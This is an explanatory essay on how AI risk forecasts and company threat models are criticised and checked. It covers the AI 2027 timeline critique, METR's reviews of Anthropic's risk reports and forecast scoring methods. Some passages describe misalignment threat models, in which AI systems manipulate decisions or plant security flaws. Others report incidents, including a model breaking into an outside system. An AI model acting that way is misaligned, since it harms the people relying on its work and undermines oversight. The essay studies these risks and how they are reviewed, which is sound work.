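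Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against the idea that the two sides had merely misunderstood each other, since each could summarise the other's arguments well. However, a reader of the published summaries noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's case left out the claim that opened the group's own summary, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If that claim is true, one failure is enough for a catastrophe, and the burden of proof looks quite different.

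The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates of the long-run risk. One of the best asked whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such abilities were found, and the concerned group would be reassured if they were not. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from the two groups by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

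An invented example shows why good cruxes are scarce.

| | Concerned person | Sceptic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance of a dangerous finding by 2030 | 50% | 10% | |
| Risk estimate if testers make the finding | 30% | 5.5% | 24.5 points |
| Risk estimate if they do not | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

Each person's present estimate must equal the average of her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Otherwise she already expects to change her mind in a particular direction and should do so now. The sceptic expects the gap to shrink to 11 points (0.1 × 24.5 + 0.9 × 9.5), and the concerned person expects it to shrink to 17. They expect it to shrink only because they disagree about how likely the finding is. If both gave it a 50% chance, neither could expect the gap to shrink, although both might still change their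 estimates a lot after learning the answer.

A useful crux must therefore be a question on which the two sides make different predictions. The earlier tournament found surprisingly high agreement between the most and least worried forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators. If both groups expect much the same from the next few years, what happens in those years can do little to settle their dispute.

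### What divided them

Both sides expected powerful AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. But they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

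The two groups' estimates were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a wider set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Some of this agreement comes from counting more kinds of harm, but the concerned group also placed most of the risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly across the millennium.

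Rosenberg and colleagues identify four sources of the disagreement about this century: how soon AI will far exceed human abilities in every relevant domain, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group began from cases in which a more intelligent species had driven others to extinction, as humans did with many large mammals. The concerned group also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which sceptics thought a poor guide to the future.

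*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on podcast debates about AI, classifies disputed premises as definitional, factual, causal or moral. All four sources of disagreement that Rosenberg and colleagues list are factual or causal, so evidence could in principle bear on them. The study's definition of "existential catastrophe" was also disputed. One reader estimated that it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers he feared, because humans might lose control of the future without dying out or becoming poor. The researchers replied that their concerned advisers had thought the definition broad enough, and that they had also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimates for that outcome were 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics. The gap remained large, though the sceptics considered this outcome about eight times as likely as an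 existential catastrophe.

### How rational people can stay apart

The disagreement between experts in these exercises may not mean that any of them was being unreasonable. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* cites Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people can't disagree if they start from identical prior probabilities and if their current beliefs and their rationality are common knowledge among them. But the paper calls the assumption of identical priors problematic, and the adversarial collaboration suggests that its participants started from different ones.

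People with different priors can agree about every piece of evidence and still move further apart in percentage points. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% and a concerned person at 25% both judge that a new demonstration is ten times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't. Bayes's rule multiplies each person's odds by ten. The sceptic moves to 1% and the concerned person to 77%, so the gap grows from 25 points to 76. To move from 0.1% to 25%, the sceptic would need evidence 333 times more likely if catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

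Lasting disagreement is weak evidence that an argument failed. Poor communication is a plausible cause in the tournament, since so many experts left. It is a less plausible cause in the adversarial collaboration, where people who understood one another's arguments spent dozens of hours on them and barely changed their estimates. Different starting assumptions explain that result better, but they don't justify everyone's estimates. In the tournament, people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for disease and nuclear war, which suggests that some were expressing a general outlook on danger that had little to do with AI.

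The participants also seem to have relied on one another, since both groups said they would learn a lot about the risk from whether their own peers changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is most likely because a trusted colleague's change of mind would signal surprising new information. Relying on peers in this way is sensible for each person, but it makes a group's members less independent. If they all wait for one another to change their minds, the group may respond slowly to an outsider's objection.

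Outside AI, adversarial collaborations seldom change participants' minds completely either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in them, about 34% reported a change of belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theories but often understood better when each theory applied. The AI participants likewise came to understand their disagreement better. Someone asking whether AI is dangerous can now ask the more specific question of why one informed group expects human dominance to last four centuries longer than another does, which an economist or historian could work on.

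The sceptics' failure to change their estimates is also hard to interpret because the organisers had chosen them for their scepticism. Choosing people who disagree helps to find objections, but it makes it hard to measure how persuasive an argument is. A commenter on the study argued that if a long argument fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records, its supporters should doubt it. Another replied that failing to persuade sceptics means much less than failing to persuade forecasters picked at random. One of the sceptics added that their views could still have moved by a few points if the debate had exposed flaws in their reasoning.

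### Why forcing agreement would make things worse

A claim gains interactive objectivity when it wins over a diverse group through open argument. A regulator faced with estimates of 20% and 0.12% might want to make the participants agree on a number, but that pressure can lead people to agree without being persuaded, especially those with the least status or time. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic worked more than twice as long as the median concerned participant. If agreement had depended on who could keep arguing longest, the sceptics would probably have had the advantage whatever the quality of their arguments.

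A negotiated figure of 5% would also make later correction harder. If the two positions had been recorded separately, a finding in 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves and resist shutdown would count against the people who had thought it unlikely, and readers could adjust their trust in each side. If everyone had agreed on 5%, nobody could tell which assumptions had failed, and the record would probably omit the objections.

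People can often agree on what to do without agreeing on the probability. Hadshar reports that after the tournament, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or 100 extra researchers, among efforts to reduce existential risks. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as they would to a 25% chance. A regulator considering a research budget could act on the two groups' agreement. A decision to ban a technology has greater downsides and might still depend on which group is right.

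### Critics who checked the model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In its scenario, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027 and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. The first step in this threat model is a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the leading AI company's best engineers can, but much faster and more cheaply. The group supported its date for this step with a quantitative model and published the code.

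Part of the model extends a trend in METR's tests. METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, using the time that people need for them. The forecasters started from tasks of 15 minutes, which AI completed 80% of the time, and assumed that this length would first double in 4.5 months. In one version, which got a large share of the weight, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The total time for endless doublings is then finite:

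4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He observed that on this curve AI could handle tasks of unlimited length after 45 months, whatever length it started from, even a nanosecond. He also argued that the forecasters had little evidence for choosing this curve over others that fit the same data.

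The forecasters said that hundreds of people had already reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. *The practical value of flawed models* describes how its writer ran the code and set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero because it looked suspicious, but did not notice how odd the curve was. The detailed criticism came from an outsider who did the work in his spare time and said he was no AI expert. He showed a draft to Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, who checked it for factual errors.

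The forecasters paid titotal $500 and replied briefly right away. They gave a longer reply in December, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

| Objection | Response |
|---|---|
| Run backwards, the model fits the past badly | Largely accepted. The forecasters traced much of the problem to a bug, and fixing it moved the median date about 9 months later |
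| One argument for accelerating growth points the other way, if it is valid at all | Accepted. Lifland agreed to remove it |
| The starting length of task makes no difference to when the curve becomes infinite | Rejected. A shorter starting length should go with a slower first doubling |
| Accelerating growth gets too much weight | Rejected. It should have had more than the original 45% |
| People shouldn't base life decisions on such a weakly supported model | Rejected. A flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone |

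Another critic, Peter Johnson, also received $500. The changes prompted by the two critics, along with a few small improvements the forecasters made themselves, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

This exchange meets Longino's conditions better than the tournament did. The critic had no official standing, but the forecasters couldn't dismiss a bug once he had led them to it, because both sides accepted the same test of whether the code did what it was meant to do. They had no such test for deciding how much to trust a model based on so little data, and neither side changed its position on that question. titotal declined to offer a rival forecast and recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters replied that anyone choosing whether to start law school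 is already betting on a date, even if she refuses to name one.

Nobody knows yet whether the criticism made the forecast more accurate. Fixing a bug improves a calculation, but it can move the answer away from the truth if another error had been cancelling it out. The forecast date has since moved in both directions. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version of the old model, put the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because its estimate of how much AI would help with the research before that point was lower. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, moved his median for a similar milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Another update later in 2026 shortened the project's timelines slightly further.

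### Who was missing

Both of the institute's exercises drew many of their participants from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and has long treated AI as a major danger. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration was recruited through referrals from the wider movement and from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that paid for the study. These participants knew the arguments for AI risk well, but many had probably learned them from the same people.

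Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had criticised the whole field of existential risk research on similar grounds in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field relied on a moral outlook few people share, in which technological progress leads to a vast and valuable future, and that this outlook affected how researchers defined catastrophe and which remedies they favoured. They wanted the field to study how humanity might die out separately from theories about why that would be bad, to recruit more widely and to give the public a say in its policy recommendations.

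Defenders of the field can reply that someone who rejects this outlook may still want to know how likely extinction is, and that a vote can't reveal the answer. This is a good reply when the question is the probability of a particular mechanism, but a weaker one when the choice of participants determines what the group discusses. Society's response was one of the four main points of disagreement in the adversarial collaboration, and people who have managed epidemics or regulated dangerous industries know things about that response that AI specialists and superforecasters probably don't.

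Cremer and Kemp also wrote that many effective altruists had engaged with their draft on its merits, but that some senior scholars had privately warned that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding, including from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy later paid for a study in which half the participants were sceptics, so it was evidently willing to fund disagreement. Even so, a young researcher who depends on one main funder may keep an objection to herself without anyone asking her to, and an organiser who counts objections will not know about it.

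### Making criticism count

Anyone who claims that an estimate has survived criticism should publish the reasons for it in enough detail for outsiders to criticise them. The Forecasting Research Institute released anonymised data and code from its adversarial collaboration, and the *AI 2027* forecasters released theirs before anyone found the bug. A risk modeller should also keep a public log that records, for each objection, what the critic said, how the team answered, how far the estimate moved, and what the critic thought of the answer. The last entry is important because a team that judges its own replies can record every objection as resolved.

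Organisers should choose critics who disagree with the model for different reasons. Eleven sceptics who all doubt long theoretical arguments will raise the same objection. A panel on AI and biological weapons might include a virologist who thinks the laboratory work is too hard, a police investigator who thinks few people would attempt it, and a health official who thinks hospitals would contain the outbreak. Each doubts a different step. Paying critics would also bring in people who can't afford to check someone else's model for free.

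A change in the estimates would not show that argument caused it, since people also change their minds because of the news, as three of the concerned participants did after GPT-4. Organisers could isolate the effect of debate by randomly assigning some experts to debate and others to read the same material and revise their estimates alone. If the debaters' estimates changed more, the difference would measure that effect. To learn whether debate had made the estimates more accurate, the organisers would have to include some questions whose answers will be known within a year or two.

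## Can outsiders test the threat models AI companies write about their own systems?

Critics of *AI 2027* could find its bug because the forecasters had published their code. When an AI company writes a threat model about its own systems, it keeps most of the evidence private, including records of what the systems did and the results of internal tests. The company stands to lose money if the analysis shows that a system is too dangerous to use, and it largely decides how much the public may read. Some secrecy is reasonable, since an exact account of a weak safeguard would help an attacker. But readers can't tell whether a passage was blacked out to protect the public or to spare the company embarrassment.

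The non-profit METR has left an unusually full record of outsiders working around these obstacles. Since October 2025, it has reviewed a series of reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models.

### Eight claims about misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues ends its developers did not intend. In an earlier report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described how this could contribute to a later catastrophe. In this scenario, AI companies and governments come to rely on AI systems for important work, such as writing critical code, and a system uses its position to manipulate decisions or plant security flaws. The system might have dangerous goals all the time or only in some situations, or it might make an innocent mistake when the stakes are high.

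Anthropic divided its August argument into eight claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that undiscovered misalignment that appears only in particular contexts has low expected harm. The seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was low as of 15 July 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company had previously called the risk "very low" and raised the rating because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

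Because the claims are separate, a critic can reject one and still accept the others, much as she can with the separate steps of an attack.

### Agreement for a different reason

METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. Its comments led to clearer wording and an improvement in METR's experimental method but changed none of the reviewers' conclusions.

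The Japanese editor Akinai Kanehiro (春夏冬, 2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that METR agreed the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR gave less credit to the safeguards and the training meant to align the models. It also doubted that the report's methods would reliably have revealed a high risk if there had been one.

| Anthropic's claim | METR's response |
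|---|---|
| The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | One of the tests behind this claim is a poor substitute for the ability that matters |
| Expected harm from undiscovered, context-dependent misalignment is low | Real incidents already fit a description that the report treats as unlikely |
| The threat modelling is sufficient | The list of dangers should also include AI systems undermining the company's own decisions about safety |
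| The overall risk is low | Agreed, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |

The difference in reasons matters to anyone using the rating. A risk that is low because a model can't do much harm may rise with the next, more capable model, whereas good safeguards could keep it low for longer. Anthropic and METR could therefore agree about the risk from July's models but disagree sharply about next year's.

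### What the public could not see

The public version of the report left out some examples of worrying behaviour by Anthropic's models and of how its safeguards responded. According to Akinai, reading these examples in the internal version led METR's reviewers to judge two routes to harm riskier, and the safeguards weaker, than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers asked Anthropic to publish four of the items it had redacted.

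So the omissions made the public version more reassuring as well as less informative. Anthropic may not have intended this. Attackers could learn most from examples of safeguards failing, so a company that redacts purely for security will still tend to remove bad news.

Commercial secrecy hid even more of the evidence in a later study. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could still publish its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Additional critics are most useful when evidence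 is ambiguous, but only METR's team and Anthropic's staff could debate what this evidence meant.

### Could the criticism have changed the conclusion?

METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in at least four reviews since October 2025. How much this should reassure anyone depends on how likely METR would have been to disagree if the risk had been high.

A reviewer's agreement that a risk is low is stronger evidence if she would probably have rejected a wrong rating. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is really high, and expects a reviewer to accept a correct rating of "low" 95% of the time. If the reviewer would also accept a wrong one 60% of the time, her agreement lowers the reader's estimate only to 6.6%. If she would accept a wrong one 10% of the time, it falls to 1.2%. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the company's report to review, and they doubted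 that its methods would detect a high risk, so on that evidence alone their agreement is closer to the 60% case. But they agreed mainly because of the models' limited abilities, which outsiders can test for themselves.

METR has also rejected an argument whose conclusion it accepted. Its May 2026 review concerned Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as a "no". More seriously, it had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests. Anthropic revised the text, but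 METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the revised version, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

In November the disagreement had more bearing on a practical decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

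Preparing for reviewers can also turn up evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff assembling records for METR found a batch that an earlier search had missed. The batch contained a fourth case of a model breaking into an outside system.

Critics have changed Anthropic's text and added to the evidence. But the rise from "very low" to "low" came after the incidents, and even a damning review would not have obliged the company to do anything. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a campaigner for AI safety, complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic has met Longino's condition that a group respond to criticism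 as far as its argument is concerned, but nobody has yet seen whether a review could change a decision to build or release a model.

### How a review overturned an official estimate

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which much of today's AI risk modelling follows, received a harsher review. Its team, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A chart in the executive summary made 100 reactors look about as dangerous to the public as falling meteorites. Critics objected that the chart left out later deaths from cancer. In 1977, under pressure from Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a seven-person group chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Its members included Frank von Hippel, who had helped criticise a draft of the study, and Walter Loewenstein, who worked for the electricity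 companies' research institute.

In its 1978 report, the Lewis group praised the method of breaking an accident into smaller events and wanted the regulator to use it more. The group could not say whether the study's probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, but it was sure the team had understated the uncertainty. It also found the study hard to follow, thought the executive summary described the study's contents poorly, and criticised how the team had handled reviewers' comments.

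In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study and said it no longer considered the study's overall risk figure reliable. About ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a stuck valve let coolant escape and operators misread what was happening. The Reactor Safety Study had drawn attention to small leaks and human error when regulators worried most about breaks in large pipes, so its threat model proved more useful than its overall risk figure.

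The Commission had published the study, so its reputation was at stake, but it did not sell reactors and it had the authority to act on what the reviewers found. The reviewers, like anyone else, could also read the technical appendices. They still complained that the study was hard to follow, and an AI company could likewise publish hundreds of pages without making its reasoning easy to check.

### How independent are the reviewers?

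In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants.

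Payment is less of a problem. METR carried out its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. But even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to stay on good terms with a company if it needs the company's permission to see the evidence. METR's published criticisms suggest that this incentive has not silenced METR. They don't prove it, because if a company can veto reviews, the public may see only those the company was willing to tolerate.

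Anthropic's report also contains Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. Claude may catch mistakes, but it is one of the models under assessment, so it isn't an outside reviewer.

The terms have since improved. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Akinai reports that six people have this access, and that Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish. Anthropic can still remove information in agreed categories, and it has the final say on what falls into them. METR may tell the public how much access it had and whether it thinks a removal was justified.

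Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Those examiners have legal authority, and even that may not be enough. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors, who had seen many of the problems but had not made the bank fix them in time.

### Criticism or a record of compliance?

Governments now ask AI companies for some of this work, in quite different ways.

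| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Binding | Voluntary |
| What a company must produce | Scenarios, risk models and estimates for its most capable models | A published safety framework and summaries of its risk assessments | An agreement with an outside auditor or evaluator |
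| Who can read the reasoning | The EU's AI Office, with public summaries in some cases | The public, apart from what the company redacts | The auditor |
| Main way to fall short | Using methods below the "state of the art" | Breaking its own framework or making false statements about risk | Failing to appoint anyone |

Jackson and colleagues note that the European code leaves "state of the art" undefined, so its effect will depend on how the AI Office interprets it. If the office treats the best published threat models as the standard, a company that covers hackers in two paragraphs will have to explain why it did not break the attack into steps. If officials accept any document with the right headings, companies will be able to comply without careful analysis. The code also expects outside evaluators to test many AI models, but a company may go ahead without them if it has searched and found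 nobody qualified.

SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its published promises but not for having a poor threat model, so cautious lawyers may prefer promises that are easy to keep. Calvin also criticizes Anthropic's separate "frontier compliance framework", which he considers weaker than its main safety policy. He says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Amodei defends this too on grounds of flexibility. The law does give critics a public text to quote and compare with what the company does, and it requires a company to justify its redactions as far as it safely can. An earlier version of the bill would have added outside audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them.

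The companies that signed the White House accord promised more on audits. According to Anthropic, they pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. But Akinai reports that the industry has no common standard yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings, so each company settles these terms in its contract with each evaluator.

What outsiders can test will depend largely on what the companies hire auditors to do. Of the two faults that METR found in May, an auditor comparing the report with the survey records would have caught one, the missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". She would not have noticed the other, that the argument ignored partial automation, unless her job included questioning the threat model. A company could keep its promise by paying only for a check against the records.

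### How much should companies disclose?

If a company published its threat model in full, critics it would never have thought to invite could examine it, as titotal did with *AI 2027*. For some threats, full publication is too dangerous. A detailed model of a biological attack might show an attacker which step to work on, and the company couldn't undo that by correcting the model later.

Companies could publish commercial secrets after a fixed delay, since these secrets usually lose value as the technology advances. Anthropic's wish not to accelerate other developers is harder to classify as a commercial or a safety reason for secrecy. Withholding information protects the company's lead, but people who fear a race to build dangerous systems may also want it withheld for safety. A company with money at stake shouldn't be the only judge of which reason applies.

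Jackson and colleagues recommend *tiered disclosure*, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. The public might get an outline of the causal story, every main claim, the range of estimates and the reasons for them. Vetted specialists would see the evidence, and a few auditors or officials would check the most dangerous details.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, has already tried something close to this. Akinai reports that it received an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report and 110 pages of extra material, and that the company answered more than 70 of its questions over two months. SecureBio agreed that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 enabling a catastrophe was very small but not negligible for known chemical or biological weapons, and low but considerably uncertain for novel ones. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, and readers can't check the evidence,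 but they know that specialists questioned the company at length.

Reviewers with private access should also say publicly whether the hidden evidence made them more or less worried. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly does this by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, none of the companies had redacted anything further that was important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement gives attackers nothing to use. If a company and a reviewer disagree about a redaction, an arbitrator employed by neither could settle it.

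### Auditors who also give advice

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, because a firm that wants more consulting work has a reason not to upset the client.

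An AI auditor who has helped design a safeguard would face a similar temptation when judging it. Anthropic's partnership with the consulting firm Accenture covers testing models and checking safeguards, but also building both companies' abilities. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Akinai reports that it would eventually like the money to come from a pooled fund or from governments. Neither arrangement exists yet. Every company would pay a levy into a pooled fund, which would choose the auditors, so no auditor would lose a contract for annoying a client.

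A strict ban on both advising a company and auditing it would exclude some of the best-qualified auditors. Few people understand these systems well, and some of the best learned by helping to protect them. A rule could instead require a gap of a year or two between the two roles. It could also apply to whole firms, because an auditor may hesitate to criticise a colleague's work even if she had no part in it.

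### An IPCC for AI

Separate audits would still leave governments with many reports on different companies, written to different standards. In climate research, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, brings separate studies together. Its authors assess the published literature, and outside experts and governments comment on their drafts. The 2021 volume on physical science received more than 78,000 comments, which the panel published with the authors' replies.

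This open process has well-known faults. The IPCC's 2007 assessment said that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound scientific basis. The Japanese government asked during review how certain the statement was, but it stayed in the report. The same assessment's projections of sea-level rise excluded future rapid changes in ice flow because the published research did not support an estimate. The assessment stated this exclusion, but readers who saw only the projected range could easily take it for the whole risk. Governments also approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts of emissions by countries' income group. A full round of reports takes five to eight years, so an assessment of AI on that schedule would describe systems no longer in use.

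The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on experts from universities, research institutes and other organisations in several countries. It comes out more often than the IPCC's assessments but, like them, mainly summarises public research. Climate scientists can argue over temperature records that anyone may download, whereas AI companies keep much of the comparable evidence private. A panel that reads only what the companies publish would face the same gaps that METR found in Anthropic's public report.

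An assessment body for AI would therefore need the right to see every company's confidential audits. It could then compare their threat models, ask why one company had ignored a danger that another took seriously, and publish short updates every few months. Its members should be free to publish dissents, because a text that every government and company had approved would probably leave out the most important objections.

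## How have expert forecasts about AI fared against results?

A reviewer can check whether a forecast follows from its evidence, but has to wait for the outcome to know whether it was right. The catastrophes in most AI threat models have not happened, so nobody can check those forecasts against results yet. Forecasters have also made many smaller forecasts about test scores, mathematics competitions and what beginners can do with an AI system's help, and some of those outcomes are now known. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected AI to progress more slowly on tests than it did. In the largest laboratory trial so far, they expected AI to help beginners more than it did.

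### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a security expert gives a break-in a 30% chance of success:

- If the break-in succeeds, her score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49.
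- If it fails, her score is (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09.

A forecaster can't expect to improve her Brier score, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If she believes an event has a 30% chance of happening, she expects an average score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.25 from saying either 10% or 50%. The Brier score also rewards forecasters for distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones, which calibration doesn't measure. In a town where it rains on half the days, a forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25, while one who announces 90% on wet days and 10% on dry days scores 0.01.

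### Weighting experts by their record

An analyst can also use scores to decide which experts to listen to. In Roger Cooke's *classical model*, which dates from the late 1980s, each expert answers the questions of interest and a set of *seed questions* from her own field, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts who do well on the seed questions get more weight (Colson and Cooke, 2017, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*).

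For each question, the expert usually gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the first, a 50% chance that it lies below the second and a 95% chance that it lies below the third. If she is well calibrated, about 5% of the true answers will fall below her range, 45% in its lower part, 45% in its upper part and 5% above it. The analyst measures her departure from this pattern with

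T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

where N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in each of the four intervals, and pₖ is the share that should have. Her accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by bad luck. The analyst multiplies it by a second score, which is higher for narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off.

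Two invented experts with ten seed questions each show how harsh this is.

| | Below the range | Lower part | Upper part | Above the range | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Expert B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Six of the ten true answers fell outside Expert B's ranges, which should have missed only one in ten. Even if her ranges scored twice as high as Expert A's for narrowness, she would receive less than 1% of the weight. Overconfidence like hers is common. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate.

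In an early test on 45 studies, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the researchers had scored the weights on the same seed questions, and by the same formula, that they had used to set them. To see whether the advantage would hold on new questions, Robert Clemen did a preliminary check of 14 studies. Cooke's weights did better in 9, which could easily be due to chance.

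Colson and Cooke answered him with a larger test. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Performance weights scored better in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

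The weighted panels' advantage came from their narrower ranges. On held-out questions, they had an average accuracy score of 0.43, against 0.54 for equally weighted panels, where a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. An analyst therefore has reason to prefer the weighted panel only if they value narrow ranges. A regulator who mostly fears underestimating a disaster might reasonably prefer the equally weighted panel's wider ranges.

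Cooke and colleagues also checked how close each method's central estimate came to the truth. Averaging the experts' central estimates produced errors 65% larger than the performance-weighted method did, and 46% larger than pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights did. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and pooling the whole distributions, which SaferAI's mixture of experts already does.

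According to *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), Bolger and Rowe argued in 2015 that ten seed questions are too few to measure an expert's calibration, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke replied in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) that they had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Those data show that performance weights help on average, but not that the weights are right for a particular panel. In one of Colson and Cooke's 33 studies, performance weights did worse on held-out questions however many seed questions the researchers used to set them.

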